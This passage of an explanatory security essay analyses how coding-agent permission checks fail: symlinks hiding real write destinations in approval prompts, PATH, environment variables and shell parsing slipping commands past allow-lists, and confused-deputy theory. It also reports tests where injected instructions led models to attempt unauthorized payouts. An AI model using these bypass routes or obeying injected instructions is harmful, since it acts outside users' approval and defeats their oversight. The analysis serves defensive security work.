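The argument from the second decision is weaker. Claude Code asks about the edit even after the user has trusted the directory, which suggests that trust alone doesn't settle the matter. Users can reasonably take the prompt as a chance to refuse, and they can only decide from what it shows them. Anthropic also doesn't treat symlinks in a trusted workspace as harmless in general, since it fixed CVE-2026-25724 and CVE-2026-39861 as vulnerabilities. In CVE-2026-39861, the write happened without a prompt, whereas in GhostApproval the user saw one. Anthropic appears to decide what counts as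 a vulnerability by whether Claude Code asked, even if the question was misleading.

Anthropic has nevertheless changed Claude Code so that versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve symlinks and warn users before writing to sensitive files, according to a passage of Wiz's report that ThreatCluster reproduces. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had added the warning to its edit and write prompts in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, nine days before it received Wiz's report. This seems to conflict with Wiz's table, which lists Claude Code 2.1.42, a later version that should already have displayed the warning if Anthropic's account is right.

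*클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a report on the Korean news site Wikitree, adds evidence about the timing. It covers research that the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026 on agents that copy a file to a destination that is a symlink. Claude Code's command-line tool asked for approval but showed only the link's path. Anthropic rejected Adversa's report as out of scope and then, by Adversa's account, quietly strengthened the tool a few weeks later. The February warning applied to the edit and write prompts, so copying through the shell may not have triggered it. Adversa also confirmed that the technique worked on five other agents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI, neither of which was among Wiz's six.

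The command-line tool now resolves the link before asking and shows the real destination. But a researcher quoted in the Korean report found that Claude Code's extension for the editor VS Code, which has more than 30 million installations, still didn't do this in version 2.1.322. In the researcher's test, the prompt showed an ordinary path inside the workspace for a file that would have been written outside it. Anthropic closed the report of this behavior as "informative", a status for reports it doesn't treat as vulnerabilities. It replied that the prompt itself was a sufficient safeguard and that the details it showed weren't part of the security control.

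The researcher asked why Claude Code requests approval for crossing a symlink if opening a workspace already means trusting its links. The researcher also pointed out that a workspace can change after the user has trusted it. If an attacker takes over a colleague's account and puts a symlink in a shared repository, the user receives it with the next routine update. In some permission modes, the extension can rename files in the workspace without asking, so a familiar name may not refer to what the user remembers. The researcher advises users to resolve the displayed path in a terminal before approving, until Anthropic changes the prompt.

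### Assumptions, fixes and evidence of harm

| Case | What the check assumed | State it ignored | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59532, Codex CLI 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 | The command's working directory marks the workspace | The folder where the user started the session | 0.39.0 ties the boundary to that folder |
| CVE-2026-25722, Claude Code before 2.0.57 | A write to a protected folder is recognisable without tracking directory changes | The working directory at the time of the write | 2.0.57 patches the validation of directory changes |
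| CVE-2025-55345, Codex CLI before 0.12.0 | A path that begins in the workspace ends there | Symlinks leading out of the workspace | Patch in 0.12.0 |
| CVE-2026-25724, Claude Code before 2.1.7 | A path that matches no deny rule leads to a permitted file | The symlink's target | 2.1.7 repairs deny rules for files reached through symlinks |
| CVE-2026-39861, Claude Code before 2.1.64 | A path inside the workspace is safe for the application to write to | Symlinks made by sandboxed commands | Patch in 2.1.64 |
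| CVE-2026-88968, Claude Code before 2.1.251 on macOS | An edit inside the workspace stays there | Redirection by code in the sandbox | Patch in 2.1.251 |
| GhostApproval, six assistants | A user who approves a file name approves the real destination | The symlink's target | Amazon, Google and Cursor shipped fixes, and Claude Code's command-line tool now shows the destination |

Most of these flaws have high severity scores. Severity is usually scored from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether an attack needs any action by the user and how badly it could affect the confidentiality of data, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The score reflects how bad a successful attack could be, but not how many attacks have taken place.

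The scores also depend heavily on the assessor's judgement and the version of the scale. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) lists CVE-2026-39861 at 10.0, the maximum, under CVSS 3.1 and at 7.7 under CVSS 4.0. The two assessments differ in their assumptions as well as their formulas. The 3.1 assessment assumes that the attack needs no user interaction and that its effects reach beyond the vulnerable component. The 4.0 assessment assumes that the attack needs some user involvement and particular conditions, and that it has no effect on other systems.

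The scores for the two deny-rule flaws in Claude Code are even further apart, although the flaws' descriptions are nearly identical. In both, a link gave Claude Code access to a file that the user had denied it. OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) gives the earlier flaw a score of 2.3, or "low", under CVSS 4.0, while GitLab gives the later one 7.5, or "high", under CVSS 3.1. The assessors judged the possible loss of confidentiality as low for the earlier flaw and high for the later one.

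Equal scores can be just as uninformative. CVE-2026-25722, CVE-2026-39861 and CVE-2026-55607 all score 7.7 under CVSS 4.0, with the same value for every metric, although the first involves an overlooked change of directory, the second a planted link and the third a confusion over git's folders. NVD, a government database, hadn't published its own CVSS 4.0 assessment for the first two and displayed the one supplied through GitHub, so its listing doesn't independently confirm their scores.

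The few exploitation records available for these flaws show no known attacks. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in Claude Code* (2026) listed no public exploit for CVE-2026-25722 in April. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) described the worktree flaw as not known to be exploited as of 12 November. It also cited a forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System that gave the flaw a 0.6% chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than for 53% of all catalogued vulnerabilities. The forecast for the October 2025 deny-rule flaw was only at the 10th percentile.

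A lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none occurred. When an agent writes through a link, the result is an ordinary file change, made under the user's own account by a program the user chose to run. Unless the user notices the change and traces it to the agent, nobody will report it. Accidents are even less likely to appear in these databases, because their exploitation records cover attacks. However, Claude Code's automatic updates delivered the fixes for CVE-2026-25724 and CVE-2026-39861 without any action by most users, which limited the time attackers had to use the published descriptions.

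Incident databases can also overstate harm. The OECD's AI incident monitor labels GhostApproval an "AI incident" in its entry *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants*. The AI-generated explanation for the label is that the flaw directly leads to harm to property. However, the entry names no victim, and the event it describes is the discovery of the flaw by Wiz's researchers.

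## How have environment variables, aliases and PATH defeated command rules?

A path rule fails when the path leads to a different file from the one the rule's author intended. Command rules have the same weakness, because the first word of a command is also a name that the shell must resolve.

### From a command word to a program

Suppose the technical writer's agent asks to run `docfmt docs/intro.md`. Bash decides what `docfmt` is in up to five stages, the first of which happens while it is still reading the line. According to *Aliases*, a page of GNU's Bash manual, the shell checks an unquoted word in the command position against its table of aliases. If it finds a match, it replaces the word with the alias's text and reads that instead. The text can contain any valid shell input, so one approved word can become several commands.

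GNU's *Command Search and Execution* describes the other four stages. Bash first looks for a function of that name, which is a named piece of shell code. It then checks its built-in commands, which the shell runs itself. If neither has a match, it checks a table of program locations saved from earlier searches. If the table has no entry for the name, Bash searches the directories in PATH, in order, for an executable file with that name.

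| Stage | What decides the result | What a rule over the string can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Aliases defined in the shell | Only that a quoted word, or one with a slash, won't be replaced |
| Function | Functions defined earlier or in a start-up file | Nothing, unless the string itself defines the function |
| Built-in command | Which shell runs the line | The name, if the harness knows the shell's list of built-ins |
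| Remembered location | Earlier commands in the same shell | Nothing |
| PATH search | The value of PATH and the contents of its directories | Nothing, unless the string itself sets PATH |

Bash treats a command word that contains a slash as a path to a program and skips all five stages. A rule that accepts only the full path of `docfmt` therefore avoids most of these uncertainties. The rule still depends on any symlinks along the path, and it doesn't control what the program does once it starts.

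A shell can remember where it found a command, which is easy to overlook. If the writer installs a new `docfmt` in a directory that comes early in PATH, a shell that has already run the old one will keep using it, while a shell started afterwards will find the new one. The two shells run different programs for the same command line, even though they have the same PATH and the same files. A harness that searched PATH itself before approving the command could pick the wrong program, much as Janus went wrong when it kept its own copy of the system's state.

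Shells also differ in the order in which they look up a command name. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024) places a group of "special" built-ins ahead of functions, whereas Bash by default looks for functions first. POSIX also lists 55 command names for which the result is unspecified. Zsh checks functions, then built-ins, then the search path, according to *Command Execution*, DESY's copy of the zsh manual. A function with the same name as a special built-in can therefore run in one shell but not in another.

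### Settings that change an unchanged program

Even when a command runs the right program file, environment variables can change what the program does. Some control simple settings such as line width, but others determine which helper program it runs and which code libraries it loads. An unmodified program can therefore execute someone else's code because someone set a variable before it started.

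*CWE-426*, an entry in MITRE's public list of weakness types, has an example that resembles an exact-match rule. A program with raised privileges runs one fixed command on one fixed directory. An attacker can't alter either, but the shell uses PATH to find the command, so whoever controls PATH chooses which program runs with those privileges.

Oregon State University's *Command Execution* explains that some commands have to be built into the shell because they modify the shell process, which a separate program couldn't do. Examples include changing directory and setting or removing a variable for later commands. Such a command may open no file and start no program, so anyone who judges it by its immediate effect will probably consider it harmless. But the shell passes its environment to the programs it starts, so the command can change what every later program does.

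### Cursor's exempt built-ins

MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-22708, describes a flaw in all Cursor versions before 2.3. In Auto-Run Mode, the agent runs commands without waiting for the user. Even with the allow-list on, it could run certain shell built-ins that weren't on the list without asking for approval. An attacker could use direct or indirect prompt injection to make the agent set, modify or remove environment variables that influenced commands the user had trusted.

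If the writer had put `docfmt` on Cursor's list, a shell built-in exempt from the list could have changed the line width before an approved run of `docfmt`. Changing a variable that determines which code a program loads can do much more harm. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the flaw's technical impact as "total".

The check implicitly assumed that each command could be judged separately. But Σ, in the earlier notation, has to include the states that accepted commands leave behind, so exempting a built-in adds states to Σ for every other rule. One exemption can therefore make an entire allow-list unsound, and the user can't discover this by rereading the list because the fault isn't in any of the entries.

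Starting a separate process for each command, as Claude Code does, stops a changed variable from reaching later tool calls. But the parts of a compound command can share a shell, so a harness still has to check how the first part affects the second.

The record assigns the flaw to six weakness classes. Four are forms of injection (CWE-74, CWE-77, CWE-78 and CWE-94), in which a system fails to neutralise hostile input before using it in a command or code. The fifth, CWE-269, is improper privilege management. The sixth, CWE-15, is external control of a system or configuration setting. It describes the flaw best because the trusted command's text was exactly what the user had approved, so it contained nothing to neutralise. MITRE's *CWE-15* warns that the leverage an attacker gains from controlling a setting "is not always immediately obvious" and that any set of examples will be incomplete.

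Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3, although the record doesn't describe what changed in the check. The flaw's severity score is 7.2 under CVSS 4.0, which assumes a difficult attack that needs particular conditions but no action by the user. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* labels the score as adjusted for the current threat, so the absence of reported exploits has already lowered it. CISA also recorded no exploitation on 14 January 2026, but the record appeared that same day, so this shows little about later use.

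An agent can also pick up variables without running a built-in. Exploit Intel's *CWE-15* lists three 2026 flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its host machine. Going by their titles, variables could enter through a workspace's configuration (versions before 2026.3.24), through a settings file in the current working directory (before 2026.3.28), or past an inconsistent filter (before 2026.3.22). In the second case, the folder in which the agent works determines its environment.

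### Reading a line as the shell will read it

Variables have also caused flaws where the harness misinterpreted text that was present in the command string. A shell command can begin with variable assignments that apply only to that command. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48721*, Warp, a development environment with a built-in agent, checked commands against its deny-list before putting these assignments into a standard form, so a command on the list could get past the check. The default profile of Warp's command-line agent relied on the deny-list as a safety boundary, with no sandbox and no user to consult. The flaw dated from an October 2025 release, and Warp fixed it in version 0.2026.05.06.15.42.stable_01.

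CVE-2025-66032, in Claude Code, involved IFS, a variable that affects how the shell divides a line into words. When the shell replaces a variable with its value, it may split the result at the characters listed in IFS, normally the space, tab and line break. The words a program receives, including its options, may therefore differ from those visible in the command string.

A flaw in Claude Code's read-only validation, the check that identifies commands that only read, allowed a command to pass the check and run arbitrary code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) attributes the flaw to errors in parsing commands related to the shell variable IFS and to short option flags. The check worked only if it parsed words and options the same way the shell did. Reliable exploitation required untrusted content in the model's context. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.93. GitLab lists it as improper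 input validation (CWE-20) and command injection (CWE-77), with a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8.

GitLab's description doesn't indicate that IFS had to have an unusual value beforehand. The case is therefore firm evidence that the parser interpreted the command differently from the shell, but weaker evidence of harm from an inherited setting. Even a parser that handled IFS perfectly would need its current value whenever an earlier command or a start-up file might have changed it.

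The user's choice of shell can also affect whether command checks work. Before version 2.0.74, Claude Code's validation of Bash commands misparsed zsh syntax for "clobbering", which means overwriting an existing file with a command's output. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) reports that this let the agent write files outside the working directory without a permission prompt, but only if the user's shell was zsh and the attacker could get untrusted content into the model's context. GitLab classifies the flaw under CWE-22, which covers paths that escape a restricted directory, and CWE-78, which covers operating-system command injection. The severity score is again 8.8.

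We learn more from the dependence on zsh than from the parsing error. With the same string, folder and variables, one user was exposed and another wasn't, because different shells interpreted the line. The ambient state σ therefore has to include the shell, and a check that works for Bash may be unsound for zsh, which is the default on Macs. Supporting each additional shell means writing and maintaining another parser, which may interpret some commands differently from the shell itself.

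*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, covers five advisories published between 13 and 16 October 2026, on Mistral Vibe, Roo Code, Junie CLI, ZCode and the Claude Agent SDK. Only the advisory on Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, comes close to the problem of shell state. Mistral Vibe classified commands with a static parser, which analyses the text without running it. The parser treated a variable's value as plain data, but Bash could expand that value at run time and execute a command hidden in it. The harness detected only the permitted command that followed.

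This flaw is CVE-2026-109429, with a score of 8.8. It affected versions before 2.25.4, and version 2.25.4 had been available since 12 September, about a month before the advisory. Roo Code's October flaw was a mistake in handling text already in the command string, specifically redirection, which sets where output goes. The Junie CLI and ZCode flaws involved server connections configured by a project, while the SDK passed on an unchecked session identifier. None of these four flaws depended on the state of the shell.

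Run-time expansion had already caused problems for other developers. NVD's *CVE-2025-58370 Detail* describes how versions of Roo Code before 3.26.0 mishandled variable expansion and indirect references, in which one variable names another. If the user had set certain commands to run automatically, an attacker who could influence the prompt could run extra commands alongside them. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-44462* describes a similar flaw in the permission system of Zed, a code editor, before version 0.229.0. It involved the same Bash feature as Mistral Vibe's flaw, and an approved command prefix could let arbitrary commands through.

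These three products failed because a static parser only reads a line's text, while the shell evaluates the line and can turn data into commands. In principle, a harness could avoid this by refusing every line with an expansion that its parser can't interpret.

### PATH and programs with approved names

PATH has also led to advisories about agents. OpenClaw had four, with fixes in versions 2026.2.14, 2026.2.19, 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.24. Its allow-list mode includes a set of "safe bins", programs the user expects to be safe to run by name.

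GitLab's *CVE-2026-29610* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, which accepted PATH settings from untrusted sources in limited situations and could then run an unintended program. According to the notice, this matters mainly when users rely on the allow-list and expect PATH to be trustworthy. Version 2026.2.14 fixed the flaw.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-32015, shows that looking up the program isn't enough. According to OSV's *GHSA-g75x-8qqm-2vxp* (2026), OpenClaw resolved the command word to a file but judged that file by its name and the form of its arguments, without checking its directory. A different program with an approved name would pass. The attacker had to influence PATH before OpenClaw's gateway process started, or otherwise control its startup environment. OpenClaw already blocked individual requests from changing PATH for commands on the host. Version 2026.2.19 required the file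 to be in a trusted directory, either a system default or one listed in PATH when the gateway started.

That definition of trust was too broad. GitLab's *GHSA-qhrr-grqp-6x2g* (2026) reports that a program with the right name could pass the check if it was in one of the directories taken from PATH. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25479 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) lists 2026.2.22 as the fixed version.

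The fixed list of default directories then turned out to be too broad as well. It included directories where package managers install software, so a program with the same name there would also pass (CVE-2026-32009). OSV's *GHSA-5gj7-jf77-q2q2* (2026) attributes the flaw to a decision based only on a file's directory. Version 2026.2.24 reduced the defaults to the system directories `/bin` and `/usr/bin` and required users to opt in to any others.

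Over these four fixes, OpenClaw's developers moved from checking a program's name to considering who could have put it there. Vijayakumar and colleagues had used a similar condition in STING, which looked for directories where an adversary could write. The last fix is inconvenient because package managers install many developer tools. A user who wants one of them on the list has to trust its directory again, including whatever else ends up there.

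The attacks required control over how an agent starts, or write access to the directories that hold its programs, and someone with either may have simpler ways to do damage. OSV's entry for CVE-2026-32015 rates the flaw medium severity because of such preconditions, although the entry also lists scores of 7.8 and 7.3, both in the "high" range. The write access needed for CVE-2026-32009 may be more likely with a coding agent than with other software, since coding agents routinely install packages.

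MITRE separates two kinds of search-path weakness. In CWE-426, the attacker controls the search path itself. In CWE-427, the path is fixed, but the attacker can write to one of its directories. MITRE's *CWE-427* cautions that people often confuse the two, and the OpenClaw records seem to show this confusion. CVE-2026-29610 involved untrusted PATH settings but is classified as CWE-427, while CVE-2026-32009 involved writable directories but is classified as CWE-426. Searching a vulnerability database for only one class could miss relevant cases.

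Setting PATH to a fixed value prevents changes to the list of directories, but doesn't protect against a writable directory already on it. PATH can also depend on the working directory, because some Unix-based systems treat an empty entry as the current folder. A script can create such an entry by accident when it adds an empty variable to the list. An ordinary command name could then run a program from a downloaded repository if that repository is the current folder.

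### Aliases

No advisory found so far describes an alias defeating an agent's command rules, though one may exist. The argument about aliases therefore relies on documented shell behavior, while public cases also support the arguments about variables and PATH.

A harness that starts a plain Bash process for each command would normally avoid aliases altogether. According to its documentation, Bash doesn't expand aliases in a non-interactive shell, the kind that runs commands for another program, unless someone turns the option on. In shells that follow POSIX, a newly started shell also doesn't inherit aliases from the one before it. Claude Code loads the user's aliases, so it doesn't get this protection.

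A harness could expand aliases before checking a command, but it would need the shell's alias definitions and would have to apply them at the same point the shell does. Bash expands an alias when it reads a command, and it reads at least one complete line before executing any of it. An alias defined in the middle of a line therefore has no effect on the rest of that line. The GNU manual calls these rules "somewhat confusing" and recommends functions instead for almost every purpose. Functions can also defeat a string rule, because Bash looks for them before built-ins and programs and so can run a function in place of the command the rule names.

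Aliases are probably more likely to cause accidents than attacks. They usually come from the user's own start-up file, and an attacker who could edit that file could already run commands whenever a shell loaded it. The "save" alias for `docfmt` would cause such an accident if the writer had defined it for convenience and forgotten it before the agent got permission to run the program.

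## Are these failures cases of the confused deputy?

Some of them are. In several of the symlink flaws, a program used its own authority on a resource that someone else had chosen. Other failures would happen even if only the user could influence the agent.

### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short article about events roughly eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details. It concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code, which Tymshare kept in a system directory called SYSX.

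1. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a file called STAT in SYSX. To make this possible, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A user learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output.
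5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system found the license and agreed, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers three obvious repairs and rejects each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when programmers wrote the output code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

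The output code was correct when it was written but became wrong when Tymshare granted the license. To discover this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Changing the operating system's rules for opening files didn't work well, because new permissions opened holes in programs that had been secure and new restrictions broke legitimate ones. When Hardy last wrote the conditions down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

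He attributes the problem to the compiler serving "two masters". It had authority from the user who ran it and from its license. It was supposed to use the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one a request relied on.

Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing between its two authorities. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would now fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also controlled access to things other than files, so the changes multiplied without producing a general solution.

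### Designation and authority

Hardy noticed that Tymshare needed one mechanism to tell the compiler which file to write and another to authorize the write. Choosing the resource is called designation, and the right to use it is called authority. A file name provides only designation, since anyone can type "BILL" whether or not they are allowed to use the file.

Mainstream operating systems keep authority in an access control list (ACL), which records who may do what to each file. The system checks the list when a program tries to write to a file, but as the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) points out, the system cannot determine whether the user asked for that particular write.

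*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises but doesn't select. It compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open automatically for anyone allowed through. A Unix program opens a file by supplying a name, without choosing which credentials to use. Even a program with very few rights has ambient authority if all of them apply automatically to every request.

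In a message to a web-standards mailing list, Miller (2009) gave two conditions for avoiding confused deputies. A system must use only permissions the requester has, and only those the requester chose for that request. Tymshare's system met the first condition, since the compiler had permission to write to BILL. It failed the second because it applied that permission to a request the compiler would never have chosen it for.

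### Close's argument about three parties

A principal is a party whose rights count in an access decision, such as a user or a website. *ACLs Don't* (Close, 2009) argues that the ACL model can't make correct access decisions when more than two principals interact, because necessary information is lost when one passes a message to the next. The paper attributes two common attacks on web applications to this flaw: cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, and clickjacking, in which a page tricks the visitor into clicking something on another site.

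In an example Close (2009) posted to the same mailing list, a photo manager and a photo printer both use a storage service. The photo manager requests a print job. The printer creates an empty file at the storage service, gives the photo manager permission to write to it and replies with the file's address. The photo manager then sends the storage service a request to copy a photo to that address.

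Suppose the printer replies with the address of one of the photo manager's other photos instead. The storage service receives a request from the photo manager to write to a file that the photo manager owns, so it overwrites the photo. The printer had no right to change that photo, but the photo manager used its own authority to write to the address the printer chose.

Ian Hickson objected on the list that the photo manager had simply trusted hostile input. Close asked what validation it should have done. Both addresses belong to the same service, and the photo manager may write to both, so it can't tell from their text that one is wrong. Refusing all addresses from other sites would prevent the attack, but also the cooperation the system was meant to allow. A coding agent has a similar problem, because it can hardly work on a repository without accepting file names from it.

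Close's argument applies to decisions based on the identity of the immediate sender. In a message that van Kesteren (2009) quoted, Close argued that looking further back along the chain of callers doesn't help in browsers. A browser tells requests apart only by the site they come from, and a page from one site can run several independent widgets. Similarly, when a coding agent runs without a sandbox, the harness, the shell and a test script from the repository all run under the same account, so the operating system can't use the account to tell them apart.

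### Who are a coding agent's masters?

In a coding agent, the harness runs with the user's permissions, and the model selects resources by writing paths and commands. A repository's author can influence both which name the model writes and what that name resolves to. The operating system receives a request from the user's account with no record of who chose the resource.

These failures don't exactly match Hardy's story, because each of the compiler's masters gave it some authority, while a repository's author gives the agent none. Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that must manage authorities from multiple sources, so on a strict reading, an agent with only its user's rights isn't a deputy. Alan Karp offers a broader definition that covers the agent in Miller's mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026): "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource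 designated by someone else." Treating the repository's author as a second master with no authority over the user's files reconciles the two definitions. If the harness could make a request on that master's behalf, the request would fail.

Karp, who works with people on AI agent safety, says they often misunderstand the problem. They look for a bug in the deputy and propose better checks on its input. Such checks couldn't have solved the problem at Tymshare, because the same file name was acceptable from one user but not from another.

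CVE-2026-39861 fits the confused deputy pattern well. Claude Code's unsandboxed application followed a link that a sandboxed process had created. The sandboxed process corresponds to the Tymshare user, and the application to the compiler. As with the compiler, using the requester's permissions for the write would have prevented the failure, because the sandbox's restrictions would have blocked it. Unlike the Tymshare user, who supplied the protected file's name, the sandboxed process could leave the name alone and change what it referred to.

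The forgotten alias that makes `docfmt` overwrite a page is different because the writer defined it, permitted the command and asked for the formatting, so there is no second master. The fault is in the rule, which describes the command as leaving the page unchanged. The same is true when a harmless agent formats the old edition of a page because its working directory is wrong, or runs the wrong version of `docfmt` because of PATH.

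A deputy can also be confused when the rule is sound. Suppose the writer permits edits to anything in `docs`, and text in an outside contributor's page leads the agent to overwrite another page there. The writer was willing to permit every such edit, so the rule meets the earlier definition of soundness. But the contributor, who had no right to change that page, has used the writer's authority to do so. A more accurate rule about paths wouldn't prevent this.

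| Case | Who determines what is affected | Does the rule or check misdescribe the effect? | Confused deputy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-39861 | The sandboxed process, through a link | Yes | Yes |
| A contributor's page leads the agent to overwrite another page in `docs` | The contributor | No | Yes |
| A forgotten alias makes `docfmt` overwrite a page | The writer | Yes | No |
| An approved build command runs a hostile script | The script's author | Yes | No, the script is a Trojan horse |

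The last row is what Hardy calls the "companion problem" of access-list systems. A Trojan horse runs with the authority of whoever started it and does what its author intended, so it isn't a confused deputy. Many transitive effects of agents' commands belong in this row, including those of the build and test scripts that make it dangerous to trust a hostile repository.

### A definition that leaves out the user's own agent

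Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define the confused deputy more narrowly. They represent permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. For an authenticated user u and a resource t that the agent accesses on u's behalf, a confused deputy attack occurs when

(u, t) ∉ R and (agent, t) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks an assistant to show everyone's salaries. The employee cannot access the personnel database, but the assistant can, for administrative work, and it answers the request.

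A coding agent running under its user's account can't satisfy both conditions for a file on the user's machine. If the agent can open the file, the user can too, so (agent, t) ∈ R implies (u, t) ∈ R. The definition therefore excludes GhostApproval and CVE-2026-39861, where the user was allowed to write to the affected files. It covers only agents with more authority than the user, but in these cases someone other than the user designated the resource.

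The framework mostly treats such outside influence as indirect prompt injection, defined as a case where an unauthenticated source supplied the instruction and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's objective. An idealized function, Hₐ, returns 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it doesn't.

One of the paper's own examples fits neither attack definition. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and text on a recipe website specifies which of the user's payment cards to use. Siu and colleagues call this a security violation because only the user should choose the card. But they also set Hₐ to 1, since paying for the ingredients serves the objective, so it isn't an indirect prompt injection. If the card belongs to the user, it isn't a confused deputy attack either. The instruction also passes the source check in their combined formula, which accepts an instruction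 from an unauthenticated source whenever Hₐ is 1. Under Karp's definition, this is clearly a confused deputy, because the website designated the card and the assistant used the user's authority to charge it.

Hₐ also takes no account of the current state of the environment, since its only inputs are the action, the earlier steps and the user's objective. If the action is the text of a tool call, an edit to `docs/intro.md` gets the same verdict whether that path is an ordinary page or a link to something else. To distinguish these cases, the definition would need to apply to the action after name resolution.

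### An audit of agent frameworks

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for confused deputies in software for building agents. The June 2026 audit covered specific public versions of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. It tested whether each product, by default, checks the actual values in a tool call against a policy before executing the call, and refuses the call if the check fails.

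None of them did. All three limited which tools the model could call, which the paper calls "capability gating". Hardy uses "capability" to mean an unforgeable reference to one resource, and a tool the model can call isn't that. A model given a refund tool, for example, also supplies the amount and destination. Checking that the destination is a properly formed account number doesn't establish that the money should go there.

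To test this, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system, and a companion test with LlamaIndex found the same gap. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, blocked the identical call because the new account wasn't on the operator's list.

| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
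|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get around its checks | None succeeded |
| 40 rounds against a model that saw the reasons for earlier refusals | It refused all 29 unauthorized calls; nine other outputs were malformed and two were harmless calls that it allowed |
| 10 legitimate calls | It allowed all 10 |
| 10 trials with a payment agent built on the model Latam-GPT | The model attempted an unauthorized payout every time, and ScopeGate refused every one |

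A related test of 27 models measured how often an injected instruction led them to attempt an unauthorized action. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which attempted it every time, to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did.

The audit is good evidence of the three products' default behavior, since anyone can inspect the code. The ScopeGate results are weaker evidence because its author also designed most of the tests. The prepared attempts did expose a mistake in an early version that let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". Mellafe Zuvic reports no CVE and didn't examine the internals of Stripe's remote service.

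The operator sets ScopeGate's policy, and the model can't change it. Mellafe Zuvic argues that a limit the model sets for itself would be circular, because an injection that corrupts the call could corrupt the limit too. Codex had this problem in CVE-2025-59532, when the model's choice of working directory determined where the sandbox allowed writes.

But ScopeGate's central check still compares names with a list. This works for payment accounts because an account number refers to the same account whatever folder the agent is in. Approved file paths wouldn't always refer to the same files. And if the operator had approved two suppliers, an injected instruction could still direct a payment to the wrong one, just as the contributor's page could redirect an edit within `docs`.

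### Do capabilities cure the problem?

Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, each of which identifies a file and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold one for STAT and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no such capability to pass on.

Miller and colleagues explain the benefit through two properties. The first is the absence of ambient authority, which they compare to needing a key for each door. A compiler with separate keys can keep track of what each is for, but it can still become confused if it tries every key until a door opens. The second, stronger property is "no designation without authority", which means a program can't refer to a resource without having the right to use it. This rules out the common attack in which someone designates a resource they aren't allowed to access.

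They acknowledge that it doesn't rule out every mistake, since "no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs". They use "capability" to mean a reference to an object, as in KeyKOS, the operating system Hardy worked on. They exclude "POSIX capabilities", which are a fixed set of broad privileges, such as the power to change the owner of any file.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) tested the claim mathematically in a small programming language. They also require that designation carry authority, but their capabilities don't have to be unforgeable. Their system checks each value a piece of code computes and stops the code if the value is a write capability that a separate policy doesn't allow the code to have.

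They define a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The final value is the same whatever the attacker does.
- The attacker could have written that value there directly.

Capabilities prevent the attack on Hardy's compiler under this definition, because the attacker can't obtain a capability for the billing file and so can't pass one to the compiler. Rajani and colleagues call this explicit designation. They also give examples that capabilities don't prevent, in which the deputy already has the capability and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it. They call this implicit designation. In one example, the deputy copies a value that the attacker controls into a protected location, much as a web server might pass hostile text to a database. In another, the deputy writes either 41 or 42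 to a protected location, depending on a setting the attacker controls.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop all such attacks if neither the deputy's code nor its initial memory contains a write capability for a protected location that the attacker wants to change. But a deputy that can never write to anything worth protecting has little use, and they say the restrictions make their language useless for almost all practical purposes.

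The disagreement with Miller and colleagues is partly about definitions. In the example with 41 and 42, the deputy chooses the location itself, so it wouldn't be a confused deputy under Karp's definition. The attack is still possible, because an agent with a capability for exactly one file can write harmful content to that file because of something it read in another.

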